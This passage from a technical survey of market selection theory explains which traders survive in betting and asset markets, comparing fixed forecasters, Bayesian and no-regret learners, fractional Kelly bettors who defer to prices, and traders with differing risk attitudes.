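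Yan's index = *ρ* + *γ*(*μ* − *σ*²/2) + ½(*d*/*σ*)²

The signs are opposite to Blume and Easley's, so the investor with the lowest index survives. The middle term appears because *μ* − *σ*²/2 is the long-run growth rate of the logarithm of total consumption. The last term is the relative entropy accumulated per unit of time.

If investors have identical preferences, the one with the smallest error wins, although Yan's calibrations suggest this takes an extremely long time. Yan also concluded that even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with persistently and substantially wrong beliefs dominate. The difference required depends on the volatility of growth. Suppose average growth is 2 per cent a year and an investor believes it is 3 per cent. If volatility is 12 per cent, the mistake adds only 0.0035 a year to the index, and a *γ* about 0.27 lower than everyone else's offsets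 it. If volatility is 3 per cent, the same mistake adds 0.056, and the investor's *γ* must be about 2.8 lower. When growth is very noisy, even a large error about the average barely changes how probable each year's result looks, so bets on that result transfer little wealth.

*Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2011) extends Yan's model to people who judge their consumption against a standard of living that follows the economy's past. Again, only one person survives in the long run, and interest rates and the reward for bearing risk approach their levels in an economy with only that person. If people differ only in how much the standard affects them, the most affected survives when *γ* is above one, and the least affected when it is below one. When *γ* is above one, a rising standard makes future consumption more valuable to the people it affects,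 so they save more.

### Why the highest index does not guarantee survival

Every survivor must have the highest index, but a trader who ties for the highest index can still vanish. This happens to a trader whose forecast lies in the middle of the tied traders' forecasts, and it requires more than three states and traders who save at different rates. Even a trader whose forecast is exactly right can vanish this way.

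In an economy with four states, each has a true probability of 0.25. Four traders each assign a probability of 0.4 to a favourite state and 0.2 to each of the others, which gives each trader a relative entropy of about 0.050. A fifth trader has the correct forecast but is less patient, with a discount factor about 4.9 per cent lower than theirs, so all five have the same index. They start with equal wealth and have logarithmic utility.

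In this example the efficiency condition takes a simple form. The wealth of the trader who favours state *s*, relative to that of the correct trader, is

2^(number of times *s* has occurred − *t*/4)

Each occurrence of a state beyond its expected number doubles its backer's wealth relative to the correct trader's. The correct trader therefore holds a substantial share of wealth only when all four counts are close to their expected values. After 10,000 rounds, the most frequent state is typically about 50 occurrences above its expected 2,500, which makes its backer about a quadrillion times richer than the correct trader.

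Whether the correct trader recovers depends on whether the counts keep returning close to their expected values. The deviations from those values form a random walk, which has one dimension fewer than there are states because the deviations add up to zero. In one or two dimensions, such a walk keeps returning near its starting point, though less and less often. In three or more, it eventually leaves for good. A trader in the correct trader's position therefore vanishes when there are four states. With two or three states, the trader survives but is negligible, meaning that the fraction of rounds in which they hold at least any given positive share of the total tends to zero.

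Blume and Easley also prove that traders at the corners of the region spanned by the group's log-odds forecasts always survive, because for each of them the counts can deviate in some direction that favours that trader over everyone else. Each corner trader comes arbitrarily close to owning everything, infinitely often.

In the four-state example, the price comes arbitrarily close to each of the four wrong forecasts in turn. It is near the truth only when all four counts are nearly balanced, which never happens again after some round. The example depends on an exact tie. If the correct trader were even slightly more patient, they alone would have the highest index and would end up with all the wealth.

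## How traders who learn fare against traders who do not

Ada, Ben and Cleo never revise their forecasts, however much evidence they see. A trader who learns from outcomes will usually ruin Ada or Ben eventually. But Cleo's forecasts were right from the start, and she drives out many learners, including some whose forecasts converge to the truth.

To compare beliefs alone, suppose again that all traders have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, and that none of them treats the price as evidence. Each then bets according to their current forecast.

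### Regret and relative wealth

Computer scientists who study repeated decisions usually judge a learner by regret. In a betting market, a trader's regret is the cumulative log growth of the best constant betting rule, chosen in hindsight, minus the trader's own. That rule bets on each outcome in proportion to how often it occurred. Nobody could know the rule in advance, so Easley and colleagues call an imaginary trader who follows it a "magic agent".

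Two traders in the same market face the same prices and the same best rule in hindsight. Both cancel when their wealth is compared, which leaves

log(Ada's wealth ÷ Cleo's wealth) = Cleo's regret − Ada's regret + log(starting ratio)

This equation is exact after any number of rounds. Easley and colleagues use it to derive their criterion for survival under the strict definition. A trader survives if and only if their regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than some fixed amount. If the gap grows without limit, the trader vanishes.

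A no-regret learner follows a rule whose average regret per round tends to zero, whatever the outcomes are, though its total regret can keep growing. Simple methods guarantee that total regret after *T* rounds is at most of the order of √*T*, and better ones lower this to the order of log *T*. An average regret that tends to zero does not guarantee survival, although work on portfolio selection has generally counted it as success. Suppose two traders start with equal wealth, and one has regret of log *T* while the other has 2 log *T*. Both averages tend to zero, but after 10,000 rounds the second trader has only 1/10,000 of the first's wealth.

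### Five traders after 10,000 rounds

Suppose the true probability is again 0.7 and two Bayesian learners join the market. Dora thinks the probability is 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 and initially gives each value a weight of one third. Emil initially regards every probability between zero and one as equally likely, so if the event has occurred *K* times in *t* rounds, his next forecast is (*K* + 1)/(*t* + 2).

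Emil is also a no-regret learner. Easley and colleagues point out that exponential weights, a standard no-regret algorithm, makes the same bets as a Bayesian with a uniform prior when its learning rate is one.

The table assumes that all five start with equal wealth and that the event occurs in exactly 70 per cent of rounds.

| | Probabilities considered | Regret after 100 rounds | Regret after 10,000 rounds | Wealth after 10,000 rounds for every 100 Cleo has |
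|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo | 0.7 only | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Dora | 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 | 0.94 | 1.10 | 33 |
| Emil | all from 0 to 1 | 2.17 | 4.47 | 1.1 |
| Ben | 0.6 only | 2.16 | 216 | practically nothing |
| Ada | 0.8 only | 2.82 | 282 | practically nothing |

Cleo's regret is zero here only because the event's frequency matches her forecast exactly. Usually the frequency differs slightly from 0.7 by chance, and someone who had bet on the actual frequency would have done slightly better than she did. Easley and colleagues show that her expected regret stays bounded however long the market runs. In the long run it is about (S − 1)/2, where S is the number of states, or one half in this two-state market. Nobody who lacks information about future outcomes can expect to do better.

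A wrong fixed forecast adds its relative entropy to this in every round, so regret grows in proportion to time:

expected regret of a fixed forecast = *T* × *I*(forecast) + Cleo's expected regret

After 100 rounds, however, Ben is level with Emil, because Emil has lost as much by learning from scratch as Ben has through his mistake. Emil's mistakes, unlike Ben's, shrink over time.

### Learning from a short list that includes the truth

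Wealth shares update the same way as a Bayesian's weights, so Dora bets exactly as three people would together if they started with a third of her money each and had fixed forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8.

The person in the middle bets exactly as Cleo does, with a third of the money. Dora therefore always has at least a third of Cleo's wealth, if they began level. In general,

a Bayesian's wealth ≥ (prior weight on the truth) × (wealth of a trader who knew it)

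where both start with the same amount. Easley and colleagues use this inequality to prove that a Bayesian with finitely many models, one of them true, has bounded expected regret. It holds in every possible history, so bad luck cannot break it. The Bayesian's regret exceeds that of the trader who knew the truth by at most the logarithm of one over the prior weight. With a weight of one third, that is 1.10. With a thousand equally weighted models it is 6.9, and it never gets any larger.

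In the long run, the two people with wrong forecasts lose everything. Dora's wealth settles at almost exactly a third of Cleo's because she was unsure at first.

In a simulation by Easley and colleagues, two Bayesians compete when the true probability is 0.7. One has the same three models as Dora, and the other also considers 0.5. Each starts with equal weight on every model, and both survive. Since the first trader's prior weight on the truth is one third and the second's is one quarter, the first should end up with about 57 per cent of the wealth they share. The extra model disadvantages the second trader only by lowering that prior weight.

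### The cost of considering every probability

Emil has no such protection, because a uniform prior gives no weight to any single probability. It gives weight only to intervals, and the interval of forecasts around 0.7 that would have done as well as Cleo's narrows as evidence accumulates. After *T* rounds, the width of that interval is roughly proportional to 1/√*T*, and so is Emil's wealth relative to Cleo's. His regret is therefore about ½ log *T*, which is 4.6 at 10,000 rounds, close to the exact figure of 4.47.

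Adding up Emil's errors gives the same result. After *t* rounds, his forecast typically differs from the truth by an amount proportional to 1/√*t*, and his expected loss in the next round is about 1/(2*t*). These losses shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite. Dora's losses have a finite sum because her forecast approaches 0.7 exponentially fast. Dora therefore meets Badulina and colleagues' condition that the squared errors in a trader's forecasts must have a finite sum, and Emil does not.

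Emil therefore vanishes if he competes with Cleo or Dora. Easley and colleagues state this result for any Bayesian whose prior covers a continuum of models. Emil declines slowly, with about 1 per cent of Cleo's wealth after 10,000 rounds and about 0.1 per cent after a million. His decline does not make the price less accurate, because by then all three traders' forecasts are very close to 0.7.

Emil's failure doesn't show up in the survival index either. The index uses the average relative entropy per round, which tends to zero for both Emil and Cleo. They therefore tie for the highest index, yet Emil vanishes. Blume and Easley note that averaging over time hides a gap that grows only with log *T*.

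Such a small gap can't withstand any difference in patience. If Emil's discount factor is 0.951 and Cleo's is 0.95, he gains about 0.001 a round on her by saving more. With average luck he overtakes her after roughly 3,800 rounds and eventually owns almost everything. (This follows from the efficiency condition itself, without the theorem that Massari showed to be wrong.)

### Why Bayesians with fewer parameters win

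Emil has one number to estimate. A trader who has to estimate *d* numbers, and whose prior is spread smoothly over all their possible values, has a regret of about

(*d*/2) log *T*

Clarke and Barron proved a version of this result in 1990. Blume and Easley applied it to markets in 2006 and concluded that, other things equal, the market favors Bayesian traders with fewer parameters to estimate. Traders with more parameters still learn the truth, but so much more slowly that they are ruined.

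Suppose the event is a team winning a match, and the market sells separate claims on a win, a draw and a loss. Draws and losses are equally likely. Emil knows this, so he only has to estimate the probability of a win. Fay estimates that probability in the same way, but she also has to learn what share of the other matches are draws, and she starts by treating every share as equally likely. If 10,000 matches produce 7,000 wins, 1,500 draws and 1,500 losses, Emil ends up about 44 times richer than Fay. By then her estimate of the share is almost always within a couple of percentage points of the truth, and nearly all her disadvantage comes from money she lost while learning it.

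The result compares traders whose models all include the truth, so it does not favour simple beliefs as such. If draws were slightly more common than losses, Emil's assumption would be false and would cost him the same amount per match for ever, and Fay would drive him out. The cost of a false restriction grows with *T*, while the cost of an extra parameter grows only with log *T*.

The comparison also depends on how the learners bet. A crowd of traders who between them hold every possible fixed forecast behaves like Emil if they all have logarithmic utility. With other utility functions, the crowd may save more or less than he does. *Market selection in large economies* (2019) extends the survival index to groups of this kind. Among groups whose members disagree, one with a higher coefficient of relative risk aversion saves less, everything else equal, and vanishes against one with a lower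 coefficient.

### When none of the models is true

A Bayesian whose list of models does not contain the truth converges to the model on the list with the lowest relative entropy with respect to the truth. The Bayesian then bets like a trader with a wrong fixed forecast, so their regret also grows linearly. Easley and colleagues prove that such a Bayesian vanishes against any no-regret learner.

This can happen even to a Bayesian whose first forecast is perfect. If Dora considered only 0.6 and 0.8, her forecast would start at 0.7 and converge to 0.6, just as the price did when Ada and Ben were the only traders.

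Easley and colleagues simulated a million rounds of betting between two learners when the true probability was 0.7. One was a Bayesian who considered three models, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. The other considered models with probabilities of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3 and chose among them using the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. In each round, the UCB learner bet on the single model with the best past results, after adding a bonus for models it had tried less often. The UCB learner held almost all the wealth for almost all of the second half of the simulation, but during the first 10,000 rounds the Bayesian had at least half the wealth about half of the time.

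That slow start is due more to UCB than to learning in general. The Bayesian settles quickly on 0.8 and so has a regret of roughly 280 after 10,000 rounds. The UCB learner is only level with the Bayesian by then, so it must have lost a similar amount by repeatedly testing models that are badly wrong. Emil has no list to help him, yet he loses only about 4.5 over the same period.

In another simulation, a Bayesian and a UCB learner have the same list of models, which includes the true one, and the Bayesian drives the UCB learner out of the market. When two UCB learners compete and one has an extra model, they end up roughly level. Unlike two Bayesians, they keep randomising between models, which erases the advantage one of them gained early on.

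Easley and colleagues conclude that Bayesian learning is fragile, because an arbitrarily small error in the list is eventually fatal. This fragility comes from short lists rather than from Bayes' rule. Emil is also a Bayesian, but in a two-state market his regret is at most log(*T* + 1) in any history, even one with no true probability behind it. If the event occurred in all 10,000 rounds, his regret would be 9.2, about twice what it is when the event occurs 70 per cent of the time.

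A longer list of candidate probabilities can leave a Bayesian with a smaller error, which takes longer to matter. Suppose a Bayesian considers all 99 whole percentages from 1 to 99, and the true probability is 0.704. After 10,000 rounds, this trader's regret is about 4.5, practically the same as Emil's. After a million rounds, it is about 43, while Emil's is 6.8. The trader eventually vanishes, as the theorem implies, but how soon depends heavily on the size of the error.

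Learning can also go wrong when a trader misjudges how informative the evidence is. In the growing economy that Muraviev studied, the average growth rate drifts over time and nobody observes it directly. Traders estimate it from total output and a public signal, but they disagree about how closely the signal is related to changes in growth. If they all overestimate the relationship, or all underestimate it, the trader with the most accurate estimate outlasts the others. If some overestimate it and others underestimate it, a trader who wrongly dismisses the signal as pure noise, and so learns only from output, can outlast one who relies on the signal far too much.

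### Small random errors in updating

A Bayesian with the right models can also apply Bayes' rule slightly wrongly. Easley and colleagues consider a trader with two models, one of them true, who keeps track of the log odds between them. Bayes' rule adds the evidence from each new outcome to the old log odds. This trader instead uses

new log odds = (1 − *η*) × old log odds + (1 + *η*) × new evidence

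in half of the rounds, chosen at random, and the same formula with the signs of *η* reversed in the others. On average, old and new evidence get the correct weight. Even so, the trader's beliefs never settle, regret grows linearly, and any learner who converges to the truth drives this trader out.

The errors multiply, so they do not cancel. One error in each direction multiplies the weight on old evidence by (1 − *η*)(1 + *η*), or 1 − *η*², which is less than one, so old evidence fades. If *η* is 0.1, its weight typically halves about every 140 rounds. The average weight stays at one only because rare runs of luck hugely exaggerate old evidence. The gambler who staked everything on the event in every round had a high expected return for the same reason.

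The theorem does not quantify the loss per round, but it is likely to be tiny for small errors. If *η* is 0.01, old evidence takes about 14,000 rounds to lose half its weight. With that much evidence, a trader can usually tell two distinct models apart with near certainty. This weakness matters in the limit, but in practice it seems much less serious than having the wrong list of models.

### When the true probability changes

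So far the true probability has been fixed. Suppose instead that the event has a probability of 0.75 for 6,000 rounds and 0.25 for the next 3,000. Dora now considers only these two values and starts by giving them equal weight. When the probability changes, her log odds favour 0.75 by about 3,300. Each later round reduces them by about 0.55 on average, so she would need about 6,000 more rounds to return to even odds. After the 3,000 rounds, she is still practically certain of 0.75, and her log wealth has fallen about 1,650 further behind than it would have if she had known when the change was coming.

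Easley and colleagues use the same proportions, with the change two-thirds of the way through, to prove that a single shift can make a Bayesian's regret grow linearly with *T*. They measure regret against a trader who knows the whole sequence of probabilities in advance, and show that this regret exceeds *T*/23, a conservative lower bound of about 390 in this example.

Emil also does badly. His forecast is close to the overall frequency of the event, which falls only from 0.75 to 0.58, and he finishes about 1,060 behind the trader who knew the sequence. His no-regret guarantee still holds, but it is relative to the best *constant* rule, and no constant rule does well here. Some no-regret algorithms are designed for changing conditions, with regret proportional to the number of changes times log *T*. However, their regret still grows when nothing changes, so traders who use them vanish against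 Cleo or a Bayesian with the right list.

### Keeping discarded models alive

Easley and colleagues propose a modified form of Bayesian updating that recovers faster. After round *t*, the trader updates their weights by Bayes' rule, adds 1/*t*² to each, and rescales them to add up to one. The addition is large enough to keep any model's weight from becoming extremely small, but it shrinks fast enough that the total loss from betting on wrong models stays finite.

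In the example, the weight on 0.25 after 6,000 rounds is at least about 1 in 36 million, so the log odds against it are only about 17 instead of 3,300. The trader needs roughly 32 rounds to overcome those odds and loses about 17 in log wealth rather than 1,650.

The guarantee has two parts, and both hold with high probability. If the true probabilities never change, regret stays below a constant. If the market's history consists of *n* stretches with different probabilities, regret against a trader who knew the stretches in advance grows at most in proportion to *n* log *T*. The trader's list must include all of those probabilities.

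This trader still reasons as a Bayesian. With *K* models, adding 1/*t*² to each weight is exactly how Bayes' rule would update the weights of someone who believes that, after round *t*, a random draw from the list replaces the true model with probability of about *K*/*t*². The rule is therefore equivalent to committing to a prior over whole histories that allows the true model to change. Dora failed to adapt because her prior ruled out such changes, and she would have done much better if she had committed to a different prior at the start.

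### Switching to a no-regret rule

The other remedy that Easley and colleagues propose deals with a list that may not contain the truth. The trader bets as a Bayesian and also calculates, without betting on it, how a no-regret rule would have done. If the Bayesian strategy falls too far behind, the trader switches to the no-regret rule for good. The permitted gap in log wealth after *t* rounds is

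*L* × √(2*t* log(*π*²*t*² ÷ (6*δλ*)))

Here *L* is the largest gap that can arise in one round, *λ* is the smallest prior weight on any model, and *δ* is the acceptable probability of switching by mistake, which they set to 1/*T*.

The permitted gap must be large because a Bayesian with the right list can fall behind through bad luck. By their own probabilities, Bayesians never expect to lose ground to another rule in the next round, which makes a large accumulated loss unlikely. Under the formula, if the truth is on the list, the trader switches with probability at most 1/*T*, and expected regret stays bounded. Regret is always at most that of the no-regret rule plus the permitted gap and *L*, so it grows no faster than √*T*, apart from a logarithmic factor.

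This guarantee is much weaker in terms of wealth than it sounds. Suppose that every trader must bet at least 10 per cent on each outcome, and that the Bayesian gives equal weight to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 when the truth is 0.7. In a market of 10,000 rounds, the permitted gap in natural log wealth at the end is about 1,760. The Bayesian is only about 280 behind Emil by then, so they never switch under the rule, even though Emil is more than 10^120 times richer. In a market of a million rounds, they would switch after about 560,000. After that they fall no further behind Emil, but they never close the gap.

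## How deferring to the price keeps a wrong forecast alive

Dora and Emil learned from outcomes, while Ada, Ben and Cleo ignored both outcomes and prices. A trader can also take account of the price, which reflects what everyone else thinks. Suppose Ada keeps her forecast of 0.8 and still ignores outcomes, but accepts that other traders may know something she doesn't. She then bets according to a probability between her forecast and the price. Betting this way, she can stay in the market for ever against Ben, who ruins her when both bet according to their own forecasts.

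### Fractional Kelly betting

Let *f* be a trader's forecast, *p* the price and *c* the weight the trader gives to their own forecast. The trader then bets

fraction of wealth bet on the event = *cf* + (1 − *c*)*p*

If *c* is one, this is full Kelly betting. Gamblers usually know the rule in another form, in which they work out the full Kelly bet and stake only a fixed fraction of it, such as half, to reduce risk. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* shows that the two forms are equivalent. A half-Kelly bettor holds back half of their wealth and bets the rest as a full Kelly bettor would. Holding money back has the same effect as spreading it across the outcomes in proportion to their market prices, because that bet always returns exactly what it cost.

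The same paper gives a Bayesian reason for choosing a particular *c*. If a trader's forecast rests on *t* observations and they think the price rests on *t*′ others, the right weight on their own forecast is *t*/(*t* + *t*′). That weight is one half if they think the price rests on as many observations as their forecast does. Many people should probably defer to the price more than that. In the online contest ProbabilitySports, the simple average of all the forecasts beat 99.7 per cent of the participants.

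When all traders use the same *c*, the price is still the wealth-weighted average of their forecasts. When *c* differs between traders, each forecast is weighted by the trader's wealth times their *c*, so a trader who defers more has less influence on the price than an equally wealthy trader who defers less.

### Half weight on the price

Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and both Ada and Ben use a *c* of one half. The last column of the table gives the expected change in the logarithm of Ada's wealth relative to Ben's.

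| Price | Ada's share of the wealth | Ada bets | Ben bets | Ada's expected gain on Ben per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | almost nothing | 0.700 | 0.600 | +0.0216 |
| 0.65 | 25% | 0.725 | 0.625 | +0.0108 |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0.750 | 0.650 | −0.0008 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 0.775 | 0.675 | −0.0136 |
| 0.80 | almost everything | 0.800 | 0.700 | −0.0282 |

When Ben owns nearly everything, the price is close to his forecast of 0.6, so deferring to it barely changes his bet. Ada's bet moves halfway from her forecast of 0.8 to the price, which brings it close to the true probability of 0.7. If she starts with 1 per cent of the wealth, she reaches 10 per cent after about 120 rounds of average luck. When Ada owns nearly everything, the price is close to 0.8, so Ben's bet moves close to 0.7 and hers barely changes. If both instead used full Kelly betting, Ada's log wealth would fall behind Ben's by an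 average of 0.0066 a round at every price.

Neither trader has an advantage at a price of about 0.697, but the price doesn't settle there, because each outcome moves wealth between them. Over many rounds, Ada's share of the wealth takes every value between zero and one about equally often, though low values are slightly more common. She has less than a tenth of the wealth in roughly one round in eight. A long enough run of bad luck can push either trader below any positive share, so neither survives under the strict definition. Both survive under the permissive one, and neither trader's wealth is negligible over the long run.

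### When a small trader grows

Suppose a trader with forecast *f* has very little wealth, and a rival with forecast *g* owns nearly all the rest. The price is then close to *g*, and so is the rival's bet. The small trader bets *cf* + (1 − *c*)*g*. As before, the difference between the relative entropies of the two bets gives the growth rate:

long-run growth of the small trader's log share = *I*(*g*) − *I*(*cf* + (1 − *c*)*g*)

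The small trader's share of wealth grows if their mixed bet is more accurate than the rival's forecast, even if their own forecast is much worse. If each trader's mixed bet meets this condition when the other is rich, neither vanishes.

When Ben sets the price at 0.6, Ada's bet is better than his if it falls between 0.6 and about 0.7886, the forecast above the truth that does exactly as well as his. Ada therefore survives if *c* is below about 0.94, so she only has to give the price a weight of just over 6 per cent. If her forecast were 0.99, she would need a weight of about 52 per cent. A trader with any forecast above 0.6 can survive against Ben by deferring enough, because a small step from 0.6 towards that forecast is also a step towards the truth.

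### When deference fails

Deference doesn't help if both forecasts are wrong in the same direction. Suppose Ben's forecast is 0.75 instead of 0.6. The price is then always above 0.7, and Ada's bet is always further above 0.7 than Ben's. *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Kets, Pennock and colleagues, 2014) proves that the trader whose forecast is nearer the truth then ends up with all the wealth. Ada's half weight on the price only delays this. Once Ben is rich, she loses about 0.009 a round to him, compared with 0.022 if she bet her own forecast.

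Cleo, who knows that the probability is 0.7, also drives Ada out. As the price approaches 0.7, Ada's bet approaches 0.75. No bet does better than one that matches a correct price, so she loses 0.0064 a round, less than a quarter of what she would lose with full Kelly betting. The same happens if a learner such as Emil brings the price to 0.7.

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* proposes changing *c* over time, by treating one's own forecast and the price as two experts and giving more weight to whichever has done better. If the weights start equal, this is equivalent to setting aside half of one's money once, at the start, and betting the other half on one's own forecast. Ada then keeps at least half of her initial share, even against Cleo, because a trader who bets exactly at the price keeps a constant share, as Bottazzi and Dindo point out. But the half she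 bets shrinks to nothing, along with her influence on the price. With a fixed *c*, she moves money from her reserve into new bets after each loss. This preserves her influence if the condition for growth holds, but otherwise she can lose everything.

### At most two survivors

With more than two traders, a trader's survival depends on who else has a forecast on the same side of the true probability. Suppose Dan, who forecasts 0.65, joins Ada and Ben, and all three give half weight to the price. Dan drives Ben out, but Ada survives even though her forecast is the worst of the three.

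If Ada and Ben both survive, the long-run growth rate of each one's log share is zero. For a newcomer with very little wealth and the same *c*, this growth rate depends only on their forecast. Its graph bends downwards, so it can equal zero at no more than two forecasts, here 0.6 and 0.8. The newcomer's share grows if their forecast lies between those two, and they vanish if it lies outside. Once Dan's share has grown, his and Ada's forecasts are the closest on either side of the truth, and Ben's lies outside them.

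Kets and colleagues ran simulations and reached a different conclusion. With a true probability of 0.6 and forecasts of 0.3 and 0.8, full Kelly betting left only the trader who believed 0.8, and the price ended up at 0.8. Both traders survived at lower values of *c*, and the condition above gives a threshold of about 0.85. When *c* was 0.01, the average price appeared to match the true probability. They then added a trader who believed 0.5 and reported that all three survived.

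Kets and colleagues found the same pattern when traders maximised a power utility of their wealth one round ahead. Raising risk aversion *γ* from 1, the logarithmic case, to 20 kept the less accurate trader in the market and brought the average price close to 0.6. They concluded that inaccurate traders survive by betting less, and that their survival improves the market's forecast. In the models of De Long and colleagues, by contrast, noise traders prospered by taking more risk.

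The finding about three survivors was wrong. Bottazzi and Giachini (2019), in *Far from the madding crowd*, analysed the same market mathematically. *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* (2021) reports their proof that no more than two traders keep a positive share, and repeats the simulations to find the error. Kets and colleagues had run each market for 100,000 rounds and averaged the last 10,000, but with a *c* of 0.01, wealth moved so slowly that the starting shares still affected the results. When the true probability was 0.6, the traders who believed 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 had average shares of 0.089, 0.519 and 0.392 under this method. Longer simulations that discarded more than four million rounds gave shares of 0, 0.668 and 0.332.

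The average price didn't exactly match the true probability either, but the gap was tiny. In the original set-up, confidence intervals for the gap almost always included zero when they were 0.002 wide, but almost never did when they were 0.001 wide. Kets and colleagues' main conclusion still holds for two traders whose beliefs lie on opposite sides of the true probability. Small bets let both traders survive and make the price much more accurate.

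### When the price beats every forecast

*The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* (Dindo and Massari, 2020) studies traders who mix their own forecast with a market consensus. The paper calls this naive learning because the traders don't work out what the price reveals about other people's information. The market is complete, and all traders are equally patient and choose how much to save. If they also have logarithmic utility and total consumption is constant, the consensus is the price, and wealth shares change just as they do for Ada and Ben.

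They prove that the price becomes more accurate than every trader's own forecast under two conditions. The trader with the best forecast must give some weight to the price, and another deferring trader must meet the condition derived above for growing when the best forecaster owns nearly everything.

If Ben survives, his log share can't keep rising or falling at a steady rate, so over a long period his bets must have the same average loss per round, measured in relative entropy, as the price. His bets are a mixture of his forecast and the price. Because relative entropy is convex, whenever his forecast and the price differ, the mixture's loss is smaller than the weighted average of their losses. The bets and the price can then have the same average loss only if the price has a smaller average loss than Ben's forecast. In the half-weight example, the average loss per round is about 0.008 for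 the price and 0.0216 for Ben's forecast. It is also about 0.008 for Ada's bets, because she survives too.

The argument fails if Ben ignores the price. If Ada still gives the price half weight but Ben always bets 60 per cent, both survive, but the price's average loss must now equal that of Ben's forecast, 0.0216 a round. Every price between 0.6 and 0.7886 loses less than that, so the price must often be above 0.7886, very close to Ada's forecast, and it is in roughly two-thirds of rounds. Because Ben doesn't defer to the price, Ada is richer than him most of the time, even though his forecast is better.

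Dindo and Massari illustrate these cases with a true probability of 0.5 and forecasts of 0.4 and 0.7. When both traders give their own forecasts a weight of 0.2, both survive and the price is more accurate than the forecast of 0.4. If the trader who believes 0.7 raises that weight to 0.9, that trader bets 0.67 when the price is 0.4, and vanishes. If instead the trader who believes 0.4 ignores the price, both survive but the price is no more accurate than that trader's forecast.

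They also prove that when some traders' forecasts are too high and others' are too low, the price approaches the truth as these traders give less and less weight to their own forecasts. With more than two states, the result requires that some weighted average of the traders' forecasts equal the true probabilities. Nobody has to know the right weights, because betting moves the traders' shares of wealth towards those weights.

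For Ada and Ben, a *c* of 0.1 typically keeps the price within about 0.022 of the truth, and a *c* of 0.01 keeps it within about 0.007. But with the smaller *c*, the price takes longer to recover after it has moved away from the truth. Half of a small gap typically closes in about 150 rounds when *c* is 0.1 and about 1,500 when it is 0.01. If both traders gave no weight to their own forecasts, any price would be consistent with their bets.

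When traders with other utility functions defer to the market price, the result depends on their attitudes to risk. If they all have power utility with *γ* above one, the price can beat every forecast even when the best forecaster ignores the price. If *γ* is below one, early luck can decide whether the price beats every forecast. In one simulation by Dindo and Massari with four traders and a *γ* of 0.5, the two more accurate traders took over the market on one sequence of outcomes and vanished on another.

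Bottazzi and Giachini show that the average price loses less information than any individual forecast, but the price in any given round can be further from the truth than a surviving trader's forecast. In the half-weight example, the price is worse than Ben's forecast in about one round in twenty. Deferring to past prices works less well. In an earlier version of their paper, Bottazzi and Giachini (2016) found that traders who adapt their beliefs to past prices make the market less accurate.

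Deference can also make the price less accurate in a market that contains accurate traders. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* simulates 100 traders with randomly chosen forecasts and a true probability of 0.5. With full Kelly betting, the price closely follows the overall frequency of the event, as Emil's forecast would. When *c* is 0.2, the price keeps fluctuating after the frequency has settled. It behaves like an average in which each outcome's weight falls by 4 per cent per round, halving after about 17 rounds. Full Kelly betting would have moved the wealth to traders with forecasts close to 0.5, but deference leaves much of it with traders whose forecasts are further from the truth.

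## How risk attitudes change who survives and who affects prices

Ada outlasted Ben by moving her bets towards the price. A trader's attitude to risk also changes how they bet, but in the complete markets described earlier it did not affect who survived, because changes in saving offset changes in betting. This result assumes that traders consume in every round, that one parameter governs both their caution and their saving, and that either their risk aversion or total consumption stays within fixed limits. It also assumes that the market contains a limited number of different beliefs. If one of these assumptions fails, a mistaken trader may survive, and a trader with correct beliefs may vanish.

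In most of the models below, traders bet on economic growth. Cleo knows the average growth rate, but Ada is wrong about it. Neither treats the price as evidence, and both can buy claims on every possible path of the economy.

### Traders who consume only at the end

*The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) studied a market that ends on a fixed date *T*. A single stock pays one dividend on that date, and nobody consumes before then. News about the dividend arrives continuously, and its expected value grows at a rate *μ* with volatility *σ*. Ada and Cleo each start with half of the stock and can also trade a riskless bond that pays out at *T*. They have power utility with the same coefficient of relative risk aversion *γ*. Ada always believes that the growth rate is *μ* + *ησ*², so she is an optimist if *η* is positive and a pessimist if it is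 negative.

Kogan and colleagues work out how the two divide the dividend. For long horizons, their solution implies

growth per year of log(Ada's final wealth ÷ Cleo's) = ((*γ* − 1)*ησ*² − ½*η*²*σ*²) ÷ *γ*

The term ½*η*²*σ*² is Ada's relative entropy per year, which always counts against her. The other term favours her if she is an optimist and *γ* is above one. It is the larger of the two when

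0 < *η* < 2(*γ* − 1)

In that range Ada survives and Cleo vanishes. If Ada is a pessimist or a more extreme optimist, she vanishes. With logarithmic utility, *γ* is one, so the range is empty and Ada vanishes if her beliefs are at all wrong.

If *γ* is 3 and volatility is 15 per cent a year, Ada can overestimate growth by up to 9 percentage points a year and still drive Cleo out. She does best when she overestimates it by 4.5 points, and her wealth then grows about 1.5 per cent a year faster than Cleo's. If she underestimates growth by 4.5 points, her wealth grows 4.5 per cent a year slower than Cleo's.

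Optimism helps because a trader with a *γ* above one gives up some growth in wealth for safety. Ada is as cautious as Cleo, but her optimism leads her to hold more of the stock. When she overestimates growth by 4.5 points, she holds exactly the portfolio that maximises the expected growth of log wealth at market prices. In the second half of the market's life, she has all her wealth in the stock, while Cleo has a third of hers in it. Ada's optimism also makes claims on low dividends cheap. Cleo buys these claims as insurance and pays for them by giving up wealth in more likely outcomes. This leaves Cleo poor in most histories, but the insurance is worth buying by her own standards.

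This result depends on traders consuming only at the final date. If they consumed throughout, an optimist with a *γ* above one would spend more, which would cancel the benefit of holding more stock. In 2004, Kogan and colleagues thought that growth in total consumption also mattered. Yan showed that growth alone is not enough, using a model in which total consumption grows but traders consume throughout.

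### When risk aversion rises with consumption

Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, looked for the general rule when traders consume at every date. Their traders have the same utility function and discount rate and differ only in their beliefs. The efficiency condition then becomes

log(Ada's marginal utility ÷ Cleo's) = constant + log(Cleo's probability of the history ÷ Ada's)

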